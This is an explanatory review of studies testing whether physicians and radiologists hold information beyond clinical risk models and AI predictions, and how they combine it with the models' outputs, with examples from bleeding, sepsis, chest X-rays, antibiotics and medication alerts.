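The swap test gave strong evidence that the physicians knew something beyond the score's nine inputs, although a hospital that looked only at this table might reasonably let the score decide. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44, and the physicians had been right in 42 of those (p < 0.001). Pairing patients by their total score gave a similar result, 36 out of 39. The conclusion doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily, because each swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each kind.

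The physicians sent home about 14% of patients. Only a few percent of these had a recorded adverse outcome, compared with almost half of those admitted, so the physicians' extra information seems to have helped mainly in recognising who could safely leave. It also showed up in few cases. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have made no difference, often because they had admitted both patients. A p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence that an effect exists, but it gives little information about the effect's size.

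### Indistinguishable patients

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, then asked which of these patients benefit from a physician's judgment. They held back a random 724 patients for checking and sorted the other 2,893 into 669 groups with identical values on the nine inputs, averaging about four patients each. In groups that small, decisions can match outcomes by luck, and testing all 669 at the usual 5% threshold should produce over 30 false positives.

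Grouping patients by total score gives larger groups. The physicians' decisions predicted outcomes within most of these groups, including those with scores just below and just above 2 and from 6 to 11. But this shows only that physicians add information to one formula, and a better formula could use the same nine inputs.

The researchers' compromise was to group patients whom a whole class of models cannot usefully tell apart. They call such patients indistinguishable. In a group of this kind, every model *f* in the class satisfies

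|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

where *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* is the outcome and α is now a small tolerance. The covariance is close to zero when patients to whom the model gives higher risks do no worse than the others in the group. Patients in a group need not have the same records. They might differ in pulse, for example, as long as no model in the class can use the difference to predict who does badly.

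For their class of models, the researchers chose decision trees with at most three questions, such as whether the score is above 7 or whether the patient has liver disease. They refined a risk estimate until no such tree could substantially improve it among patients with similar estimates. They then divided patients into seven groups by ranges of this estimate, compared with more than 5,000 possible combinations of the inputs.

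Within each group, the method turns the physician's decision into a prediction. Suppose that 30% of a group had adverse outcomes and that physicians admitted 80% of the group. Adverse outcomes occurred in 36% of the patients they admitted and 6% of those they sent home. The method then predicts a 36% risk for a new patient in the group if the physician admits him and a 6% risk if the physician sends him home. If decisions and outcomes had been unrelated, both figures would have been 30%, and the physician's decision would not have changed the prediction.

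Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, this method has a lower average squared error than every model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between decision and outcome, minus an allowance of 2α. In the example, the covariance is 0.048, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.009 before the allowance. The actual gain is 0.014, from 0.210 to 0.196. The difference between 36% and 6% is large, but it reduces the error by only about 7% because the physician's decision separates out just one patient in five.

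The real gain was about as modest. On the 724 held-out patients, the average squared error was 0.144 (confidence interval 0.128 to 0.161) without the physicians' decisions and 0.136 (0.121 to 0.154) with them. The intervals overlap heavily, and the researchers conclude that physicians' judgment did not significantly improve the predictions overall. Because both sets of predictions are for the same patients, a confidence interval for the difference in error would be a sharper comparison.

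The seven groups can also help a hospital decide when to rely on the physician. For each group it can admit everyone, send everyone home or follow the physician's decision, which makes 2,187 possible policies. The researchers describe two:

- **Mostly physicians.** The hospital admits everyone in the highest-risk group and follows the physician in the other six. This automates 7.6% of decisions. It has a sensitivity of 99.7% and unnecessarily admits 77.0% of the patients who have no adverse outcome. The physicians did exactly the same, because they admitted everyone in the highest-risk group too.
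- **Mostly automatic.** The hospital follows the physician only in the middle group, where his decisions add most. This automates 86% of decisions and reduces unnecessary admissions to 53.6%, but sensitivity falls to 97.4%.

Among the 724 patients, the mostly automatic policy would avoid roughly 100 unnecessary admissions but miss about seven more patients who needed care. Alur and colleagues caution against it because guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%. The policy may also perform worse on other patients, since the researchers used the same 724 patients to discard inferior policies and measure the rest.

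The choice of models affects what the groups mean. A physician with no private information may still beat every three-question tree by combining the nine inputs in a more complicated way. The pairs of identical patients rule out that explanation, but the seven groups do not. With more patients, the researchers could use a richer class of models, which might reduce the physician's apparent contribution.

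*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same approach to reading X-rays. The algorithms were often more accurate than people on average, but human judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. Human judgment added a lot of information when several algorithms agreed, perhaps because algorithms trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

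### What the extra information is worth

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* proposes a measure called agent-complementary information value. Like the marginal value that Amin and colleagues define, it is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain, in average payoff on a particular decision, from adding a second source of information. An analyst can calculate what the clinician adds to the model or what the model adds to the clinician.

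The Dallas results provide a rough example, with the value of information measured as the reduction in average squared error. Predicting the overall readmission rate for every patient gives an error of about 0.165. Using the model's high or low label reduces the error to 0.159, and adding the clinicians' label reduces it to 0.154. The clinicians' label therefore adds about 0.005, nearly as much as the 0.006 from the model's label alone. The model's label adds about 0.004 to the clinicians' label. These figures use the model's label instead of its full score, and they come from the same patients who supplied the percentages, so they probably overstate how much the clinicians add.

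The value of the clinicians' information also depends on the decision. Suppose a nurse's visit is worthwhile for any group of patients with a risk above 20%. With only the model's label, the hospital would visit the roughly 665 patients labeled high-risk. With the clinicians' label, it would also visit about 75 patients whom only the clinicians called high-risk, about 30% of whom came back. But if visits were cheap enough to be worthwhile at any risk above 8%, the hospital would visit everyone with or without the clinicians' label. Their information would then have no value for this decision, although a large enough swap test would still detect it.

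Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use a similar calculation to check for private information. They compare the best possible performance using the model's inputs with the best possible using those inputs plus the person's decisions. If the second is higher, the decisions contain information that the inputs don't. When there are many inputs, an ideal decision-maker can seem perfect by memorising the data, so they group similar cases and measure performance on held-out cases.

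*Information Complementarities* applies its measure to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Each of five image-reading models added information to the radiologists' reports, worth at least 20% of all the information available from the reports and models together. The reports also added information to every model. However, a program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which probably discarded much of what the radiologist had written and may explain some of the models' apparent advantage.

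Complementary value is an upper limit on improvement, and people may not reach it. In an experiment in the same paper, 421 online participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. The researchers built two equally accurate models. One used two features that they had made hard for participants to interpret, so it had about twice the complementary value of the other. Yet across all conditions, participants' errors fell by almost the same amount with either model (6.2 and 6.0 percentage points). The model with more complementary value had a clear advantage only when participants also saw an explanation that highlighted where it could add to their own judgment.

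### When the decision affects the data

All these methods require data on each patient's outcome and assume that the expert's decision did not influence it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Hospital records often violate the assumption in two ways.

One problem is selective labels, which arise when a past human decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose 100 patients with identical records are due to go home on Tuesday, and the physician notices that 20 are frailer than their records suggest. If discharged, 10 of these 20 would be readmitted, as would 10 of the other 80. The physician keeps the frail patients in hospital for a few more days, so the data on Tuesday's discharges show 80 patients and 10 readmissions, a rate of 12.5%. An analyst cannot detect the physician's information in these data, because it determined which patients they include. If the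 hospital trained a model on the data and relied on it to discharge all 100 patients, it would expect 12 or 13 readmissions and get 20.

The other problem is that treatment can change the predicted outcome. Suppose the physician sends 100 patients home, again with identical records, but knows that 20 of them have recently lost the relative who looked after them. Their risk is 30%, and the risk for the other 80 is 10%. He arranges nurse visits for the 20, which reduce their risk to 10%. Both groups now return at the same rate, so the swap test does not detect what he knew. If the visits worked even better, the 20 would return less often than the rest, and his concern about them would look mistaken. If the hospital then stopped using his judgment and the visits ended as a result, it would have 14 readmissions per 100 patients instead of 10.

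In the bleeding study, the same dependence could make physicians look better informed than they were. Patients can have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding only if they are in hospital. A physician might admit one of two identical patients at random, when both would stop bleeding without treatment. If a specialist treats the admitted patient as a precaution, the data show an adverse outcome for her and none for the patient who went home, so the physician appears to have identified the patient at higher risk. The data also omitted returns to other hospital systems, which makes decisions to discharge look safer.

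Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller in these hospitals because a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides whether to intervene. This removes the most obvious bias, in which physicians intervene to justify their own admissions. But patients in hospital still have more opportunity to receive an intervention than patients at home.

Several methods reduce these problems, but each has drawbacks. Alur and colleagues recommend their 2024 method for outcomes that a decision cannot alter, such as whether a patient already has a disease at the time of the examination. The method therefore suits diagnosis better than readmission, which hospitals try to prevent. Researchers can also ask clinicians for a risk estimate separately from the decision, as the Dallas team did, and record what help each patient then receives. The estimate reveals knowledge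 that a yes-or-no decision would hide, but if the help prevents the outcome, a correct estimate can still look wrong.

Random allocation can separate the accuracy of a physician's warnings from the effect of the care they prompt. If the physician flags 20 patients but the hospital has only 10 nurse visits, it can draw lots to decide who gets one. The return rate among flagged patients without a visit then shows whether the warnings were right, and the difference between their return rate and that of the visited patients shows whether visits help. A real trial would need hundreds of flagged patients, and a hospital could justify the lottery only if it lacked enough visits for everyone.

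### Antibiotic prescribing in Denmark

Some past decisions didn't affect the outcome that was later recorded. Ribers and Ullrich studied one such case, suspected urinary tract infections in Danish general practice. A doctor can send a urine sample to a laboratory but must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before the result arrives. The laboratory tests the sample for bacteria whether or not she prescribes, and the antibiotic can't change the result because she takes the sample first. Selective labels remain a problem only for patients whose doctors sent no sample.

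In *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019), Ribers and Ullrich trained a model on laboratory results and administrative data to predict which samples would contain bacteria. They then simulated policies that overrode doctors' decisions for some patients, either delaying the antibiotic until the test result arrived or giving it immediately. These policies would have reduced antibiotic use by 7.42% without reducing the number of bacterial infections treated. The reduction comes from using recorded data to correct doctors' errors.

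Their later paper, *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-making* (2024), deals more directly with private information. Letting the algorithm make every prescribing decision did not improve on the doctors. Leaving some decisions to doctors, where they had useful diagnostic information, reduced overprescribing by 20.3%. The doctors had seen the patients and heard their symptoms, so they plausibly knew things the administrative data lacked. The reasoning is similar to the swap test's, in that among patients with the same predicted risk, a doctor with private information will prescribe more often to those whose samples turn out to contain bacteria. Both savings are simulated from past records, and doctors who knew that an algorithm was making some of the decisions might prescribe differently.

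### Testing for heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studies how emergency physicians choose which patients to test for a heart attack. Selective labels are a serious problem here because untested patients have no test result. The researchers trained a model to predict from the record who would benefit from testing, then looked at the cases where physicians had departed from its predictions. A departure could be a mistake, or the physician could have had information the model lacked.

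Physicians tested some patients whom the model had rated low-risk. If the physicians had seen a warning sign outside the record, these tests should have found more disease than the model predicted. The tests did not find more, and the patients gained little from them, so the researchers conclude that physicians tested too many low-risk patients.

For high-risk patients whom physicians did not test, the researchers looked at later outcomes. If the physicians had good private reasons to skip the test, these patients should have stayed well. Instead, many went on to have serious heart problems or die. Later events can be observed in untested patients, but they are an imperfect substitute for a test result, since a patient can have heart disease without suffering an event in the following weeks.

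Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency shifts, because some teams test more readily than others and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they fall ill. If the patients are otherwise similar, differences in their later health can be attributed to the testing. This comparison also supported the conclusion that physicians tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors, because payment for each test would encourage too much testing of all patients. The researchers suggest instead that physicians use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

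Their evidence concerns groups of patients at the extremes of predicted risk. Physicians may still have useful private information about other patients, including some in the middle, where the model is least certain. A physician could pass the swap test because of what patients tell him and still misjudge risks that are plain from the record.

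## Experiments in which people adjust a model's prediction

A physician may know something that a model doesn't use and still combine it badly with the model's estimate. Hospital records seldom show what the physician knew when he made a decision, or what he would have decided without the model. Researchers can instead run experiments in which they give some people an extra fact, a model's prediction or both, give others neither, and compare the groups' errors.

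### Forecasting demand with private information

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while looking at an algorithm's predictions. Participants could also have private information, which the algorithm lacked. Its value was high in one condition, low in another, and mixed in a third.

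As the researchers expected, participants leaned towards giving the algorithm the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. A constant weight can work fairly well when private information is equally useful for every product, but not when its usefulness varies, as it does between the woman with heart failure and the man with failing kidneys.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which variables the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Participants became better at judging how far to depart from its predictions, and their errors fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

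Undoing a 20% increase in error takes a 17% reduction, and undoing a 61% increase takes a 38% reduction. The two remedies may therefore remove much of the error that constant weighting adds, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

Listing a model's variables takes little effort. The clinicians in the Dallas study did not know which predictors their hospital's model used, and a list of all 24 would fit beside the score. A list works better for a points score than for a language model that reads whole discharge summaries, because the language model has no short list of variables. A hospital could still tell clinicians which documents the language model reads.

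Online participants are an imperfect substitute for clinicians. The researchers gave participants their private information, whereas the ward physician had to hear about the daughter's move and recognise that it mattered. The participants also had no medical training, which could help clinicians see which facts are new to the model or make them more confident in their own reading of facts it already has. In the older studies that Bishop and Trout reviewed, expertise usually made no difference when people could depart from a statistical rule, so clinicians may well share the participants' habit. But the size of the errors, and of the improvement from disclosure, could be quite different on a ward.

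### Radiologists with and without an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays of real patients from Stanford's hospital system.

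The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's predictions, giving four conditions. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can clarify an ambiguous X-ray. For example, a cloudy area could be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has a persistent cough helps a radiologist decide which.

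The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and estimates the probability of each of several abnormalities from the image alone. The researchers told the radiologists this, showed them 50 examples of its predictions, and tested their understanding before they began.

The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
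- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then read them again with the predictions.

The last two versions let the researchers see how a radiologist's estimate for a given patient changed when the AI's prediction appeared. The main results were similar in all three versions.

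For each abnormality, a radiologist moved a slider to give its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad abnormalities, airspace opacity (in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (in the heart and the middle of the chest).

The researchers scored these estimates against the judgment of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital, who read all 324 X-rays with the clinical histories. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average estimated probability was above 50%, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with them. The researchers didn't use medical records because most chest abnormalities have no definitive test and doctors order further tests mainly when an X-ray worries them, which would have brought back the problem of selective labels.

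By this standard, the AI had a C-statistic of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unassisted estimates raised the C-statistic to 0.88, so those estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

When radiologists saw only the X-ray, the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' answer was 22.6 percentage points. Giving them the patient's clinical history reduced the gap by 0.9 points, or 4%. With the AI's predictions, the gap rose by 0.3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance, even though the radiologists moved their estimates about 4 points closer to the predictions. They also took slightly longer over each patient.

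On average, gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped when radiologists were unsure, but did harm when radiologists had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

The average gap is an imperfect measure because it can be smaller for overconfident answers than for well-calibrated ones. Suppose 10 of 100 similar patients have an abnormality. A radiologist who gives all 100 a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but has an average gap of 18 points, while one who gives them all 0% has a gap of only 10. An AI prediction in the middle of the range could therefore increase the gap by making a radiologist less sure. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since radiologists also made more wrong recommendations about follow-up when the AI was unsure.

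The radiologists seem to have taken the task seriously. They agreed with the specialists as often as the doctors who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford did. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### What the clinical history was worth

The five specialists had read the clinical histories, which could exaggerate the benefit of showing the histories to radiologists. If a history misled both groups in the same way, they would agree more often without being right more often. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other standards. Each column of the table shows the effect of adding one kind of information to the X-ray alone, and a minus sign means the average gap became smaller.

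| Who or what set the right answer | Change with clinical history (points) | Change with AI predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists who saw the history | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| The same, counting only clear-cut cases | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| The same, after correcting each radiologist's calibration | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Other participants who saw the history | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.3 | +1.9 |

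A change of less than about 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The benefit of the history is clear only when the people who set the standard had also read it, and it disappears when they had seen only the X-ray. Neither kind of standard can settle whether the history helps. People who never saw the history cannot recognize when a radiologist has used it well. In the third row, some of the benefit seems to have come from estimates that were closer to the right level overall, not from better distinguishing between patients.

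How the AI compares with the radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them when the specialists set the answers, but only 43% or 48% when other participants did. Those lower figures could understate the AI's relative accuracy, because the participants may share reading habits that make them agree with one another. Giving radiologists the AI's predictions had no clear benefit under any standard in the table.

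The history was also private information that a hospital could supply to a model, since all of it was written down. CheXpert did not use it partly because removing identifying details from written notes takes a lot of manual work. A model trained on both the notes and the images could gain much of the advantage that the history gave the radiologists. The radiologists had never met the patients, so they knew how a patient looked or walked, or whether her daughter was about to move away, only if somebody had recorded it. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the value of what a ward physician learns in person.

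### Two mistakes in using the AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how the radiologists had combined their own estimates with the AI's. They started from Bayes' rule in odds form and raised each part, the radiologist's own odds and the AI's likelihood ratio, to a power that measures how much weight she gave it. A perfect user would have a power of 1 for both. The version that best fitted the data was approximately

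final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

The power of 0.26 means that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, a mistake called automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues analysed this double counting in theory.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but can't on its own make a radiologist worse off, because she still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but by too little. Ignoring the overlap between her information and the AI's can make her adjust in the wrong direction.

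Suppose that 15% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist estimates 60% for one patient after studying the X-ray. The AI's estimate is 30%. She should lower her estimate, because the AI examined the same X-ray and usually gives more than 30% when she gives 60%, which suggests that she has overrated what she saw. If she follows the formula, she instead raises her estimate to 64%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% looks like evidence of the abnormality because it is twice the base rate. Its likelihood ratio is 2.4, so she multiplies 1.5^0.88 by 2.4^0.26 and gets odds of 1.8.

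The radiologists in the experiment did something like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas ideal use of the AI would have lowered them. The table groups their readings by how ignoring the overlap affects the AI's evidence. The changes are again in percentage points of the average gap.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change | Change with ideal use |
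|---|---|---|---|
| Understates the AI's evidence | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Overstates the AI's evidence | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Reverses the direction of the AI's evidence | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Across all the readings, the actual changes average about +0.2 points. Ideal use would have reduced the gap by nearly 8 points, roughly a third. The researchers estimated that figure with a machine-learning model fitted to the experiment's own data, and real radiologists might never reach it. The formula also simplifies how the radiologists behaved. It predicts the right direction of change in every row, but much smaller changes than the actual ones.

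The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, which is the kind of disclosure that helped the online forecasters. They should have been able to infer that the AI hadn't used the clinical history, but they couldn't infer how much of what they saw in the X-ray it had already taken into account. A list of a model's inputs helps people recognise facts the model doesn't use, such as the daughter's move, but it gives them less guidance on how far to trust their own reading of evidence that the model also uses.

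About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't target the AI well by reserving it for junior radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Martin, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from assistance. This fits the view that people underuse AI predictions because they overestimate their own accuracy.

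### Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI

Since the radiologists used the AI poorly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital would do better to divide the work. They simulated a form of deferral, in which a rule uses the AI's prediction for each case to assign it to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

The rule weighs the cost of errors against a cost of $10 for each radiologist's reading. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed abnormality. They did not know what a missed abnormality costs in dollars, so they tried a wide range of values.

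For airspace opacity, the AI should read almost every case if a missed abnormality costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the rule assigns more cases to radiologists, but never more than about half, and usually without showing them the AI's prediction. When the rule is set to minimise errors, it leads to fewer errors than the radiologists made on their own and saves $4.90 of their time per case. If radiologists used the predictions ideally, they would instead see them in most of the cases they read, because the predictions could only help.

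In this experiment, the AI's predictions helped radiologists most when it was confident that the abnormality was absent, but the AI alone outperformed radiologists with AI on those cases. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure.

The rule can miss private information because it assigns each case by the AI's prediction alone. When the AI is confident, nobody reads the patient's history, even in the rare case where it would change the diagnosis. On average this did no harm here. A similar rule for readmission might leave every patient with a low score to the model. That could easily include the woman with heart failure, whose score is 14%, and nobody would ask who manages her medicines.

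The savings may also be smaller in practice. The simulation covers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist who has to check an X-ray for broken ribs must look at it even if the AI has already decided about the lungs. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases might also read them differently, whereas the simulation assumes they would behave as they did in the experiment.

### Advice on treating sepsis

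*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on treatment choices in which the AI's advice was often poor. Doctors who treat sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. The AI system compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases in its database and recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate among them.

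In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations scored better overall than the treatments doctors had given. The score combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. The advantage disappeared for the patients about whom a doctor would most want advice, those with abnormal readings in many organ systems and those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

The researchers then wrote descriptions of six such complex cases and gave four to six of them to each of 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided one case without help and received the same kind of advice on all the others. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every possible treatment for each case. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the experts' top rating, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

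| Advice shown | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one AI recommendation did better than both unaided physicians and the AI's recommendations alone, which would count as complementarity. But their improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). Their advantage over the AI was much larger, although the researchers had to simulate the results of always following its advice, using choices that unaided physicians had made.

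In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw which options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less direct kinds of advice to work better, because earlier studies, including a 2025 trial with primary care doctors, suggested that people rely less blindly on an AI if it leaves the final choice to them. Some of the physicians who saw several options were frustrated by opposing suggestions.

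Physicians rarely treated a recommendation as all-or-nothing. When it was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. These nearby treatments were far more likely to have the experts' top rating than treatments further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose nearby treatments less often than unaided physicians did. This suggests they could partly tell good advice from bad, but the researchers judged the quality of the advice case by case, and there were only six cases. Physicians who saw a recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

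Private information could explain why the physicians improved on weak advice. The case descriptions included physical examinations and scans from the patients' discharge notes, which the AI had not used. But every physician saw these details, so the experiment could not measure their effect. A design like the radiology experiment's, with the examinations and scans left out of some descriptions, would have shown whether this information helped physicians correct the AI.

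The advice may also have worked by making physicians think again. Seven wrote that it led them to think harder or reassess the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt as though someone were watching and judging the decision. If this is why they improved, they did so by paying more attention to evidence they already had.

The experiment has other limits. The physicians were mostly academics who had agreed to take part in a study about AI, and they read about patients they could not examine. The experts' ratings are also a substitute for knowing whether each patient would have survived.

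### When the advice conflicts with the clinician's view

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that a model can be more accurate than a physician only if it sometimes contradicts him. They also argue that physicians don't know how to use a prediction that contradicts them, so better models alone won't lead to better decisions. They suggest structured procedures for working with a model, and say that the model must be able to change a physician's mind when he is wrong.

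A physician who disagrees with the model may be right, so a procedure that always pushed physicians towards its prediction would do harm in some cases. It would be more useful to ask the physician to name the fact behind the disagreement and then check whether the model already uses it. In the sepsis experiment, conflicting advice seems to have prompted some physicians to look at the case again, so conflict can help without persuading them to accept the model's prediction.

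In a companion study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they used several AI tools for sepsis treatment. The tools offered eight kinds of information, including unusual features of a case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. How useful physicians found each kind depended partly on whether it added to what they already knew. The study measured how the physicians reasoned and what they valued, so it can't show whether their decisions improved. But it supports the idea that doctors want a model to contribute something new rather than a score that repeats their own suspicions.

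### The average across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combinations tended to do better than either alone where people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI where the AI was stronger.

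The two clinical experiments fit that last pattern. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists when judged by the specialists' standard, and adding a radiologist to it usually reduced accuracy. In the complex sepsis cases, the physicians did better than the AI, and a single recommendation may have improved their performance further.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not require experiments to give people private information, and, as Rastogi and colleagues pointed out, many experiments of this kind are designed to exclude it. The average loss is therefore weak evidence about a physician who knows something that the model doesn't. The comparison of stronger and weaker partners is also inconclusive, because people can outperform an AI either because they have more information or because the AI is bad at the task.

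The radiology experiment gave some radiologists both the clinical history and the AI's predictions, so it tested whether private information makes a combination work better. The history changed the effect of the predictions by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point either way. Radiologists who knew more than the AI were no better at using it than those who had only the same image. The test was weak because the history itself helped by less than a point. A fact as important as a broken leg might have produced a different result, and an experiment could deliberately include such cases.

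## Overrides and patient outcomes in practice

The radiologists' and physicians' answers in those experiments did not affect any patient's care. On a ward, a physician who overrides a model changes the patient's care, which can change the outcome that would have shown whether the override was right.

### Comparing overridden and accepted recommendations

Suppose a model recommends another day in hospital for each of 200 patients. The physicians follow it for 100 of them and send the other 100 home. Within 30 days, 20 of the patients who stayed and 10 of those who went home are readmitted. The lower rate among those sent home doesn't show that the physicians were right to override the model, because they sent home the patients who looked healthiest. Perhaps only 4 of those patients would have been readmitted after an extra day. In that case the overrides caused six readmissions and freed 100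 bed-days. The hospital might accept that trade, but it can't tell from its records that it made one, because they don't include how many of the patients sent home would have been readmitted if they had stayed.

Comparing doctors by their results can mislead too. In *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024) model a doctor whose patients either need an intensive treatment or don't. She sees a noisy signal for each patient, which averages +1 for those who need the treatment and −1 for the rest. She treats everyone whose signal is above her threshold. A more skilled doctor has a less noisy signal. The threshold depends on things other than skill, including her beliefs about her patients and how the hospital pays her.

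Take two doctors whose signals are equally noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. Each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need the treatment.

| Doctor's threshold | Patients treated | Treated patients who needed it | Untreated patients who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 118 | 85% | 11.3% |

Two doctors can be equally good at diagnosis but have different thresholds for treatment. A reviewer who checks only the treated patients would prefer the doctor with the higher threshold, while one who checks only the untreated patients would prefer the doctor with the lower threshold. Likewise, a physician who often overrides a model may predict no better or worse than the model, but want to treat more patients or fewer.

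A useful comparison of physicians' decisions with a model's recommendations needs an estimate of what would have happened to the same patients if the hospital had followed the model. The number of patients treated should also be the same under both.

### Overridden medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and drug interactions, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The rules are cruder than most risk models, but the doctor faces a similar choice.

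*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a note on AHRQ PSNet from the American patient-safety agency, describes a study by Nanji and colleagues covering three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers also examined the reasons staff gave for overriding alerts of all kinds and judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, though the share varied greatly by kind of alert. The note adds that medication alerts have yet to improve clinical outcomes.

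| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% |

Private information could explain much of this pattern. A doctor may order a second drug of the same kind because she is about to stop the first, or prescribe a drug despite a recorded allergy because she knows the patient has since taken it without trouble. The software often lacks this information. An alert about age or kidney function reminds her of something already in the record, and she seldom has a good reason to ignore it.

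Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also followed what happened to patients. They took 2,448 overridden alerts from six intensive care units and agreed on criteria for judging overrides of each kind of alert, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, or was receiving it only for comfort at the end of life. Two pharmacists applied the criteria independently, agreed on 92% of the alerts, and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Some alerts were plainly mistaken. For example, when a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software treated the old drug as still active.

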